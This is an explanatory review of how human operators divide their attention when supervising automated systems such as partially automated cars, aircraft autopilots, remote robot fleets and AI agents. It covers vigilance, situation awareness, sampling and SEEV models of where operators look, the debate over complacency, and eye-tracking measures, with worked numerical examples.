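# How human operators divide their attention around autonomous systems, and how to measure and predict it

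## Who watches autonomous systems, and what attention means

Many systems called autonomous still have someone who watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. That person, the operator, may be the driver of a car that steers itself, a pilot using an autopilot, someone monitoring a fleet of robots on a screen, or the user of an AI agent. Operators usually have more in front of them than they can take in, so what they notice depends on where their attention is. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied parts of this problem since at least the 1940s, using laboratory tasks, eye trackers, simulators, accident reports and mathematical models.

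One operator might watch two hospital delivery robots from another room. Each robot has three video feeds, from a ceiling camera, its head and its gripper, so the operator's monitor shows six. One robot starts a risky task, carrying a tray of medicine past a patient on crutches, just as the other swings its arm across its own camera. The arm is harmless, but it moves fast and fills a picture, so the operator looks at it and nobody watches the tray for two seconds. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's gaze on a display with this layout. Their paper, *Attune*, uses a similar hospital scenario to explain that designers should want the other robots not to draw the eye while one does high-risk work.

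Whether a two-second lapse in attention does harm depends on how soon the operator looks back and how much time the situation allows, which differs a good deal from job to job.

### Operators and how long they have

All these jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, instead of controlling it continuously. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan split this work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Monitoring tends to become the main task because, as *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* explains, operators have to work out what state the machine is in before they can decide whether it needs help.

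The most familiar operator is the driver of a car with partial automation, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must keep watching the road. SAE International, an engineering body, classes these systems as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE's chart, printed in *SAE Update* (2022), requires the driver to supervise constantly and to steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires. The driver therefore has to notice both hazards on the road and any failure of the car to respond to them, possibly without a warning. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the car alerts the driver in time to resume driving. At Level 2, the driver may have only the time left before the car reaches the hazard. At 30 metres per second, a fast motorway speed, a car travels 60 metres while the driver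 looks away for two seconds. Once drivers look back, they still need time to respond. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a newsletter article, gives a range from a fraction of a second in the best case to tens of seconds when the situation takes thought.

An airliner has two pilots, and one at a time controls the flight path. The other is called the "pilot monitoring", formerly the "pilot not flying". An advisory committee to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recounts that the name changed because it made better sense to describe pilots by what they do. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) makes each pilot responsible for knowing both the current and the intended flight path, and the pilot monitoring must stay ready to intervene. SKYbrary's *Flight Path Monitoring* (2025) defines monitoring largely as comparing live data with expected values, including the autopilot's mode, and it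 also includes watching the other pilot. Pilots often have more time to respond than drivers do. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) contrasts aircraft with pressurised-water reactors, where some failures develop within a few seconds and only an automatic response is fast enough. But pilots can't stop an aircraft in mid-air while they think, and they have less time close to the ground.

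Some remote supervisors of fleets watch feeds continuously, like the hospital operator. They are limited by fan-out, the number of vehicles or robots that one operator can handle at once. In *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, Sato, Politowicz and colleagues (2022) discuss future air taxis and cargo aircraft. They expect one pilot to control one aircraft directly, but one operator to manage perhaps 10 to 15 by assigning flight paths. They base this estimate on earlier studies of roughly similar tasks.

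Other remote staff watch a vehicle only when it sends a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this arrangement for its driverless taxis. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. That ratio is a poor measure of fan-out because the agents do not monitor the cars. They answer questions, and Waymo wrote in a letter quoted by TechYes that these exchanges "typically last only seconds".

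When an autonomous system requests help, the operator knows where to look but can still give a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The investigators have not yet said why the agent answered wrongly, so it would be premature to call it a lapse of attention.

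It is also not known outside the companies how often such questions arise. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how often their remote staff step in, and all seven declined to say. Some supervision happens in person. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork that found staff quietly following delivery robots that seemed to navigate the streets unassisted, and driving them by hand to their standby spots in the morning.

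The newest of these operators is the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as changing software or handling correspondence. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, describes the usual arrangement as agents doing office work while a person is meant to monitor them and may intervene. The user mostly reads text and has to spot one wrong step among many plausible ones. If the agent is set up to pause for approval before a step, the user can take as long as they like. Otherwise, they have only until the step takes effect, which may be no time at all when the agent deletes a file or sends a message.

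### Kinds of attention

"Attention" covers several abilities that can fail separately. Selective attention is focusing on one source and ignoring the rest, as the hospital operator does when watching the tray. Divided attention is following two things at once, such as the tray and a colleague's voice. Sustained attention is staying attentive through long stretches when nothing happens.

An operator watching six feeds on a screen cannot really divide attention among them all, because the eye resolves fine detail only in a small central patch of its view. The operator mostly selects one feed after another in quick succession, which is why much of the research concerns the order and timing of looks.

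Research on sustained attention, or vigilance, is best known for finding a vigilance decrement, a decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person finds it "impossible" to keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. Sato and colleagues, drawing on the same tradition of experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, make the milder claim that detection can drop over 30 minutes or less. The milder claim is safer because people can still detect some signals as their detection rate falls.

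What operators look at can also differ from what they take in. Plant managers used to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, even though they must have looked at the dial. People can also notice a movement at the edge of vision without turning to it, or hear an alarm without looking at it. Gaze is still a reasonable proxy for attention. Zhou and colleagues appeal to the premotor theory of attention, which ties a shift of attention to the preparation of an eye movement. A recording of gaze is therefore decent evidence of what an operator could have seen, but weaker evidence of what they took in.

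Eye tracking alone also cannot show why an operator looked somewhere. In the hospital, the swinging arm drew the operator's gaze because it was large and fast. Psychologists call this bottom-up attention. When the operator turns back because they know that accidents happen with trays near patients, their goals and knowledge direct their gaze, which is called top-down attention. The SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy and value) combines both kinds to predict where an operator will look. Either kind can cause the same jump from one feed to another, so a designer who wants to prevent the bad jumps without discouraging the good ones needs to know which kind caused each jump.

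### Words for what the eyes do

Most eye trackers are cameras that estimate, many times a second, where a person is looking. Researchers turn that stream of positions into a few standard units.

A fixation is a period, typically a few tenths of a second, in which the eye stays nearly still on one point. The eye jumps between fixations and takes in little during the jump. An area of interest is a region of the scene or display, such as one camera feed or a car's mirror, that researchers define so they can assign looks to it. A glance is an unbroken period of looking within one area of interest, made up of one or more fixations. Researchers have to choose a minimum duration for a glance. Zhou and colleagues ignore any shorter than 100 milliseconds because they reason that the gaze was only passing through.

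The dwell share is the percentage of time for which the operator's gaze rests in one area of interest. Suppose the hospital operator watches for one minute and looks at robot A's gripper feed in three glances of 14, 9 and 7 seconds. The glances total 30 of the 60 seconds, so the feed's dwell share is 50%. Robot B's head feed gets 12 seconds (20%), and the other four feeds get 12 seconds between them (20%). For the remaining 6 seconds (10%), the operator's gaze is between feeds or off the screen.

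These figures depend on how the researcher draws the areas. Suppose there is one area per robot instead of one per feed, and 9 of the 12 seconds on the other feeds were spent on robot A's. The same recording then gives robot A a dwell share of 65% and robot B 25%. Dwell shares from two studies are comparable only if the researchers drew their areas the same way.

A dwell share also doesn't capture the timing of looks. Thirty seconds on one feed could be a single stare, during which the operator could miss an entire ten-second event on another feed. It could also be thirty one-second glances with looks elsewhere in between, which would give the operator a good chance of catching the event.

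### Situation awareness

Watching gives the operator situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. These three levels come from a 1995 account by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, which Sato and colleagues follow. At the first level, the hospital operator sees the robot, the tray and the patient. At the second, the operator understands that the robot's path crosses the patient's. At the third, the operator foresees that they will meet in about four seconds. An operator who reaches only the first level knows everything on the screen but doesn't act on it.

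People often confuse situation awareness with attention. Situation awareness is the understanding an operator builds up by attending from moment to moment, and it can last after they look away. Bainbridge described something close to it twelve years before Endsley's account. She wrote that a plant operator carries in their head the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and very little raw data. This takes time to build, so operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

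### Why reliable automation is harder to watch

Bainbridge's short paper on process plants, with examples from the flight deck, is the classic argument that supervising a machine gets harder as the machine gets better. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including checking that the automation works.

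Monitoring is difficult partly because failures become rare. An operator will not monitor a controller effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time, and the vigilance experiments suggest that trying harder would not help much. If an alarm is added, somebody has to notice when it is broken. Bainbridge considered other remedies and found problems with most of them. Operators will not watch a display of the acceptable limits for each reading when failure is very unlikely, and a computer that can work out the limits could do the checking itself. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them not to trust it.

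Because failures are rare, lapses in monitoring also usually have no consequences. A pilot who skips a check on a flight where nothing goes wrong gets no sign that skipping it was a mistake. *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014), written by an aviation working group, lists this lack of feedback among the barriers to good monitoring.

The other part is that the operator has less to do. People who control a process by hand keep track of its state as they work. Those who only watch it don't, so they must act on minimal information when they take over. Their skills also fade, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Yet takeovers happen when something unusual is going on, which takes more skill than average. Automation can also hide developing trouble, because a controller that compensates for a slow drift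 keeps the readings normal until it can't compensate any further.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, even with more attention. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She was writing about chemical plants, but the problem seems to apply fairly strongly to users of AI agents.

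Endsley later called this general point the automation conundrum. She writes in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the lower its operators' situation awareness and the less likely they are to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from her professional society, attributes this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

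Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the consequences of a miss justify. It makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, so some of the decline in monitoring that the conundrum predicts is reasonable. Counting how often operators look at the system is not enough to separate this reasonable decline from complacency.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but they are less good at showing how large it is. The size matters because a worse operator does not always make the whole system less safe. In an invented example, an automated system fails once in 100 hours and its operator catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through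 every 1,000 hours. An improved version fails once in 10,000 hours and its bored operator catches half, so one gets through every 20,000 hours. The operator and system together are now twenty times safer. But anyone who had assumed that the operator would still catch 90% would have expected one missed failure every 100,000 hours, and would see five times as many as they had planned for.

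## Theories of how operators divide their attention

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded pilots' eye movements during real flights to improve the layout of cockpit instruments. They concluded that how often pilots glance at an instrument shows how important it is. The human factors researcher John Senders found this unsatisfying because it described where pilots had looked but gave no way to calculate where they should look. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, recounts how Senders found a way to calculate this while rereading a paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how often one has to measure a signal to know what it did between measurements.

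### How often a signal needs a look

A signal's bandwidth is the highest frequency at which it changes. By Shannon's sampling theorem, one can reconstruct a signal with a bandwidth of W hertz from separate readings by taking at least 2W of them a second (strictly, slightly more). With fewer readings, fast swings fall between them, and the readings fit a slower signal that never existed. Senders treated each look at a display as a reading, so a pointer with a bandwidth of W hertz needs 2W looks a second.

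In his periodic sampling model, the operator looks at every display at exactly this rate and at even intervals. If a look lasts D seconds, the display takes up this share of the operator's time:

2 × W × D

The shares for all the displays add up. If the total goes above 1, the operator has too much to watch.

Suppose a remote operator watches a delivery vehicle through three displays. The battery temperature has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, the speed 0.10 Hz and the distance to the nearest obstacle 0.25 Hz. The operator must look at these displays 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 times a second, or once every 10, 5 and 2 seconds. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, the total of 0.8 looks a second takes up 32% of the operator's time. Three such vehicles take up 96%, which leaves 2.4 seconds in each minute for everything else. A fourth would bring the total to 128%, so the operator's fan-out is three.

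Senders did not believe that anyone looks at displays this regularly, and he called the model "simple and unrealistic". When several displays are on different schedules, a look at one will eventually come due while the operator is still busy with another. In his random constrained sampling model, the operator doesn't follow a schedule but chooses which display to look at next at random. The probability of choosing a display is its bandwidth divided by the total bandwidth of all the displays.

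With three vehicles, the bandwidths total 1.2 Hz, so each obstacle display gets 0.25/1.2, or about 21%, of the looks. That averages one look every 1.9 seconds, just within the 2-second requirement. But the looks are random, and the chance that the next five all go elsewhere is (1 − 0.208)⁵, so about 31% of the gaps are too long.

In the random model, operators also glance longer on average at displays they pick more often, because consecutive looks at the same display merge into one glance. The average glance lasts D/(1 − P), where D is the length of one look and P is the probability of picking that display. With looks of 0.4 seconds, this comes to 0.51 seconds for an obstacle display and 0.42 seconds for a battery display. A longer glance at a fast display therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the display is harder to read.

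Neither model accounts for what the operator saw last time. In Senders's conditional sampling model, the operator's next look depends on how uncertain they have become since the last one. He gave the example of someone trying to read beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader will look up sooner if the infant was near the edge or heading for the water at the last look, or if it is an active infant.

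The mathematics starts from the signal's autocorrelation, written ρ, which measures how closely its value now resembles its value τ seconds ago. For the kind of irregular signal that Senders had in mind, with all frequencies up to W equally represented, it is:

ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

If the operator last read a value θ, the best guess after τ seconds is θ × ρ(τ). The standard deviation of the error in that guess is σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²), where σ is the signal's overall standard deviation. Just after a look, ρ is 1, so the operator knows the value exactly. As ρ falls towards zero, the old reading becomes useless and the best guess returns to the signal's long-run average, which is zero here.

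Eisma gives the example of a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, a standard deviation of 100 degrees and an upper limit at 100 degrees, which the operator has just seen at 70 degrees. A tenth of a second later, the best guess of its position is 68.9 degrees, with a standard deviation of 17.3, and the chance that it is past the limit is only 3.6%. The chance peaks after 0.47 seconds. By the same equations, it is then about 24%, compared with 8% if the operator had last seen the pointer at zero. The operator should therefore look again sooner after seeing the pointer near its limit, even though the bandwidth is the same in both cases. Senders considered several rules for when to look, including looking when the chance of a crossing is highest and looking as soon as the chance passes a level that the operator is willing to accept.

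The three-vehicle calculation leaves out a good deal besides the last reading:

- The operator doesn't have to reconstruct the signals. They only have to notice when one crosses a limit, which can take fewer looks.
- People can see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is. Senders later argued that an observer who reads both needs only W looks a second. Each vehicle would then fill 16% of the operator's time, and six would fit.
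- Looks vary in length. If a camera picture takes a full second to understand, one vehicle with three such pictures fills 80% of the time.
- Moving the eyes takes time, and so does dealing with a problem. An operator who is 96% occupied with looking can't do much about what they find.
- Displays can carry information about each other. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a driver who sees the state of one object can often infer the state of its neighbours.
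- People forget readings. Moray offered this as the reason why they look at slow displays more often than the theorem requires.
- Some sources have no obvious bandwidth. A message from an AI agent appears once and then stays on the screen.

Some of these omissions make the figure of three vehicles too low and others make it too high, so it isn't a safe limit in either direction. It is more useful for comparing displays or for showing that a proposed job is far beyond what anyone could do.

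The periodic model also implies that drivers no longer need to do some of the looking they give up when they switch on partial automation. *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment* (Byrne and Kirlik, 2004) reports that when Senders applied his ideas to driving, he proposed that drivers' scanning depends partly on how well the car holds a straight line without correction. A car that steers itself holds its line better, so drivers need to check its lane position less often. Other traffic, however, is as unpredictable as before.

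### What a miss costs

In Senders's experiments the dials didn't represent anything, so no dial mattered more than another. On a real display, missing a low fuel reading can be far more serious than missing a small change in speed, even if the speed changes all the time.

Jaime Carbonell, who later tested his ideas together with Senders, added these costs in 1966. He described the instruments as a queue of customers waiting for one server, the operator's eye. While the operator serves one, the others wait, and the chance that one of them has crossed its limit goes up. Each instrument has a cost C for an unnoticed crossing and a probability P(t) of having crossed by time t. In Byrne and Kirlik's version of the equations, the total cost at stake is the sum, over all the instruments, of:

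C × P(t) / (1 − P(t))

Looking at an instrument removes its C × P(t) from that total, so the best instrument to look at is the one with the largest product of cost and probability.

Suppose an operator loses 100 points for missing a battery fault and 5 for missing a speed error. If the chance of a battery fault is 1% and the chance of a speed error is 10%, the products of probability and penalty are 1 and 0.5. The operator should look at the battery first, even though a speed error is ten times as likely. Looking brings the battery's probability back to nearly zero, so the operator should check the speed display next. Carbonell's model still works when the operator has too much to watch to meet Senders's requirement. If a fourth vehicle is added and some displays have to wait, the ones with the smallest products wait.

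Looking takes time that the operator could have spent on something else. In the 1970s, Tarald Kvålseth included both the cost of sampling and the cost of errors in one model. Sheridan asked the more basic question of how long a supervisor should wait before looking again. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), he assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and wants the greatest payoff over time. He used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of a look before the supervisor takes it. The analyst lists what the look might show, works out how much better the supervisor could act in each case, and averages these gains, weighted by probability. The look is worth taking if the average gain exceeds its cost.

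A stripped-down version shows how the answer behaves. Let each look cost c, and let the expected loss per second start at zero after a look and grow by k for every second that passes. With T seconds between looks, the average cost per second is c/T + kT/2. The cheapest interval is:

T = √(2c/k)

If the operator loses 1 point per look and k is 0.02, the operator should look every 10 seconds. The best interval grows with the square root of the points lost per look, so losing 4 points per look would only double it to 20 seconds.

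All this describes what operators should do, and people don't quite do it. *Supervisory sampling and control*, a NASA record, describes an experiment in which people predicted a randomly varying signal and paid for each sample. Their choices differed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

### The SEEV model

A well-informed operator can use costs and bandwidths to decide where to look, but these don't explain why the operator in the hospital turned to a harmless robot arm. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model from about 2001 to cover both cases in a single formula. The formula combines four terms into a score for each area of interest, and the operator is more likely to look next at an area with a higher score.

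Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates a person at work in a cockpit or control room. Their version adds the terms:

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display or its surroundings, and the lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the operator's attention. Because a computer model requires numerical values, Gore and colleagues had to define each term more exactly than a verbal theory would.

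Salience (S) is how strongly an event draws the eye. In MIDAS, it is a property of the event rather than the display, so a cockpit screen is salient only while it shows an alert. A change scores 1 if it doesn't increase brightness, 2 if it does, 3 if it increases brightness and also moves, and 4 if it flashes.

Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the area, and it is the only term with a minus sign. MIDAS calculates it as the angle between the area the operator is looking at and the possible next one, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.

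Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something to change at a given location. In practice, modelers use bandwidth as a proxy for it. The person running the simulation sets bandwidth to none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1. Only change that the operator can't predict counts. Gore and colleagues give an altimeter a bandwidth of zero during a controlled descent because it moves continuously but at a constant rate.

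Value (V) is how much the area matters to the operator's tasks. It equals the importance of each task times the area's relevance to that task, summed over all tasks. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

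Byrne and Kirlik give a form of the model that multiplies expectancy by value:

P = s·S − ef·EF + (ex·EX × v·V)

Carbonell's model multiplies the probability of an event by the severity of its consequences, which makes sense because an operator has no reason to look if either is zero. In the additive form, an important display that never changes still attracts looks. People may well look at such a display, even though it seems wasteful, for instance because they are not sure that it will never change. Byrne and Kirlik found that the additive form fitted people's gaze better than the multiplicative form in a laboratory task with four gauges.

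Adding the terms gives very different predictions from multiplying them. For the three displays of the delivery vehicle, expectancy is scaled so that the fastest display scores 1. Obstacles matter most (value 1), the battery nearly as much because it could catch fire (0.8), and speed less (0.4). Every weight is 1, and the example leaves out salience and effort for now. The additive scores are then 1.0 for the battery, 0.8 for speed and 2.0 for obstacles, and the multiplicative scores are 0.16, 0.16 and 1.0. Dividing each score by the total for its form gives the predicted share of looks. If all looks last equally long, this is also the predicted dwell share, counting only time spent on the displays.

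| Display | Expectancy | Value | Bandwidth alone | SEEV, added | SEEV, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery temperature | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 26% | 12% |
| Speed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Obstacle distance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62.5% | 53% | 76% |

The battery display's share of attention is 26% in the additive form and 12% in the multiplicative form. Including effort widens the gap. Suppose the battery display sits 45 degrees away from the other two, so that its effort score is 0.5, and effort has a weight of 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 from the battery's score lowers its share to 24% in the additive form and 5% in the multiplicative form. With an effort weight of 0.4, the multiplicative score would be negative, so it could not be used directly as a probability. The formula gives a score for attractiveness, and the modeller still has to decide how to convert it into a probability.

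A more basic difficulty is that the inputs are often only rankings. In their studies of pilots, Wickens and colleagues ranked the areas and tasks, then used the smallest whole numbers that kept the order. Three areas numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well have been numbered 1, 2 and 10, which would change the predicted shares of attention. Such data make it hard to tell whether people add or multiply the terms. Byrne and Kirlik used gauges with measured bandwidths and values in points, which is the main reason to take their result seriously. But they had run only 15 students by the time of the report, and pilots or drivers may not combine the terms in the same way. Gore and colleagues, including Wickens, were using addition five years later.

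Analysts also don't always use all four terms. Wickens thought expectancy and value should guide a skilled operator, and saw salience and effort as distortions that matter less after training. A formula with only expectancy and value describes roughly where an expert should look. Adding salience and effort is meant to make it describe where people actually look, including when they make mistakes.

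### Predicting whether an operator notices an event

An operator's job often depends on noticing one event in time, and a dwell share can't predict whether they will. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2016) describes N-SEEV, an extension of SEEV that predicts how likely people are to notice a critical signal and how quickly they notice it. The N stands for noticing.

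The ordinary SEEV terms move the simulated eye among the displays. When an event occurs, its salience raises the score of the area where it appears, and the simulation continues one look at a time until the eye lands there. Running the simulation many times gives a spread of delays. The predicted chance of noticing the event in time is the share of runs in which the eye reaches that area before a deadline.

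One can do a simple version by hand for the delivery vehicle, using the multiplicative scores without the effort term and assuming that each look is independent of the one before. The battery display gets 12% of the looks, and a fault there appears only as a change of number, which has no salience. If each look lasts 0.4 seconds, the operator reaches the display after 3.3 seconds on average, and the chance of reaching it within 2 seconds, or five looks, is 48%. If the number flashes instead, it has a salience of 4, which at a weight of 0.25 adds 1 to the battery's score. The display then gets half of all the looks, the average delay falls to 0.8 seconds, and the chance of a look within 2 seconds rises to 97%.

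MIDAS treats perception as a series of stages, so it can also represent operators who look at a display without taking in what it shows. An item inside the cockpit starts as undetected, then becomes detected and then comprehended, but it advances only if the simulated operator looks at it for long enough. The program reports the time from the start of a salient event until the simulated operator detects it.

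Wickens and colleagues suggested that people don't necessarily look more often at places where salient events tend to happen, and may even look there less. This makes sense if operators expect an alarm to alert them. Checking less saves effort, but if the alarm fails, operators who aren't in the habit of checking may miss the event.

### When missed failures count as complacency

In 2000, Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the conclusion that an operator who misses a failure of an automated system has become complacent. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

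Their argument builds on the sampling models. An operator watching several things has to look away from each most of the time, and some failures will happen during those gaps. Suppose the best schedule gives a display one brief look every 10 seconds, and a fault shows there for 2 seconds. An operator who follows the schedule perfectly will miss roughly four such faults in five. Catching more of them would mean neglecting something that matters more. A miss therefore shows only that the operator wasn't looking at that moment, or looked and didn't take it in.

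On this view, operators are complacent if they sample the display less often than an optimal observer would. Operators who sample more often than the optimum are overly sceptical and waste attention that other tasks need. This definition is normative because it depends on how behaviour compares with a standard, not on its result. An operator who hardly ever checks is therefore complacent even if they happen to look up in time.

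The definition also lets us calculate how much less often an operator should check a more reliable machine. In the simple formula T = √(2c/k), k becomes the failure rate multiplied by the loss from each second that a failure goes undetected. If failures become 100 times rarer and nothing else changes, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times longer. It is therefore sensible for the operator to check a tenth as often, but complacent to check a hundredth as often.

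To apply this to a real operator, one has to know how often the system fails, how long a failure stays visible before it does harm, how much harm it does, how likely one look is to reveal it, and what the operator gives up by looking. An experimenter can set most of these values, but someone investigating a crash usually can't find them all. The failure rate may be the hardest to find because it has to be the rate for that system in those conditions.

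It is also unclear whether the calculation should use the true failure rate or the rate the operator had reason to believe. An operator who has seen no failure in 1,000 hours can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate as high as about one failure in 330 hours. If the true rate is one in 10,000 hours, the best checking intervals for the two rates differ by a factor of about five and a half, so the same checking could count as complacent under one rate and excessive under the other.

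The costs raise a similar problem. A driver who considers only the risk to themselves will calculate a longer interval between samples than one who also considers the risk to pedestrians. To apply Moray and Inagaki's standard, somebody must decide whose losses matter, which is a moral or legal question that can't be answered with a model of sampling.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the approach to existing laboratory data in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They calculated the best way to sample an automated task in a flight simulation where participants also had other tasks. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the others did, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring grew more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with that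 explanation, presumably because growing trust should have made their monitoring worse.

Their optimum was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the square-root rule reliability changes the answer a great deal. Both can be correct for the task they describe, so two careful analysts who model the job differently could disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

Researchers who keep the more usual meaning of complacency can reasonably reply that one can compare how well people catch the same failures with different kinds of automation, or with none. If people consistently do worse with reliable automation, their attention has changed in a way designers need to know about, even if no one can compute the optimum. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency as a matter of attention in this way,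 and reports that it occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

That last finding doesn't settle the argument. Practice with feedback should correct a mistaken habit, so one that survives might be a stubborn fault, or it might have been close to optimal for the task from the start. The comparison between conditions is enough for a designer who wants to know whether people will catch a failure. Moray and Inagaki's point seems the right standard for deciding whether an operator is to blame, and a missed signal is not enough by itself.

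### What the theories leave out

These theories treat looking as a series of choices among sources of information, but people don't always have to weigh the sources. Eisma studied people who had to judge whether two moving objects would collide, as an air traffic controller does. When the paths met at a shallow angle, people seemed to use the shortcut of assuming that the object closer to the crossing point would get there first, and they followed the objects smoothly with their eyes. At wider angles, they mostly looked back and forth between the objects and the crossing point. The greater distances at wide angles fit SEEV's effort term, but nothing in the formula represents the shortcut. Eisma concluded that the model needs such shortcuts to describe real gaze accurately.

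The model also leaves out habit and context, although Wickens recognised both. Pilots learn a "hub and spoke" scan, in which the eyes keep returning to a central instrument, and they may follow it even when the outer instruments show nothing new. Context changes what people expect from one moment to the next. For example, a driver who sees that the person in the car ahead is on the phone will watch that car more closely. An analyst can raise the expectancy score for that car by hand, but the adjustment then comes from the analyst's insight rather than from the model.

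The sampling models also assume that changes in a display reliably indicate what the operator cares about. Byrne and Kirlik noticed that the fastest dials in Senders's original experiment also crossed their limits most often, so it was unclear whether people had learned to follow the movement or the limit crossings. In ordinary work, the two don't always occur together. A camera feed full of moving leaves changes constantly but rarely shows a danger, so an operator who follows its bandwidth will give it far too much time.

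None of the formulas has a term for boredom or time on the job. If the display and its weights stay the same, they predict the same looks in the fortieth minute as in the first. They therefore can't account for the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as a watch goes on. One could lower the weights over time, but the theories provide no rule for how much.

These theories also explain little about differences between people. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and did a tracking task by hand. Students whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at both monitoring the system and manual tracking. They also tended to be more prone to boredom, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the two questionnaires. The experimenters concluded that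 personality affects who becomes complacent. But if these students had simply trusted the automation too much, they should have had more attention left for the tracking and done it better. The questionnaires may therefore have identified people who were less attentive or less motivated in general. SEEV could represent such people by giving each of them different weights, but an analyst would first have to record where each person looks to find the weights.

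## Gaze recordings, awareness probes and operators' own explanations

Most records of where operators look come from eye trackers. Researchers also stop the task and ask operators what is going on, or replay a recording afterwards and ask them why they looked where they did. An operator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### From samples to glances

The operator first looks at known points on the screen to calibrate the eye tracker. The desk-mounted tracker that Zhou and colleagues used then takes 60 samples a second, so it produces 3,600 pairs of coordinates for each minute the hospital operator watches.

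Software then sorts the samples into fixations and the jumps between them. A common method is to count movement as a jump if the estimated position changes faster than a set speed from one sample to the next, and to count the slower stretches as fixations. The analyst also chooses a minimum duration for fixations, such as 100 milliseconds, which is six samples in a row at 60 samples a second. Blinks leave gaps in the recording, which the analyst has to fill or discard.

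Researchers then assign each fixation to an area of interest. An error of one degree moves the estimated position by about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away, so when small areas are side by side, some fixations are assigned to the wrong one. Researchers can reduce these misassignments by keeping the participant's head still or drawing large areas. Eisma and his co-workers at Delft did both in their study of people watching dials.

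The analyst can now calculate the usual measures. In the earlier example, the hospital operator's three glances at robot A's gripper feed lasted 14, 9 and 7 seconds, an average of 10. They fill 1,800 of the 3,600 samples, so the dwell share is 50%. If the glances ran from 0 to 14 seconds, from 25 to 34 and from 53 to 60, the longest gap between them was 19 seconds. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* calls such a gap "neglect latency". This measure is more useful than the dwell share for judging whether the operator could have missed something brief.

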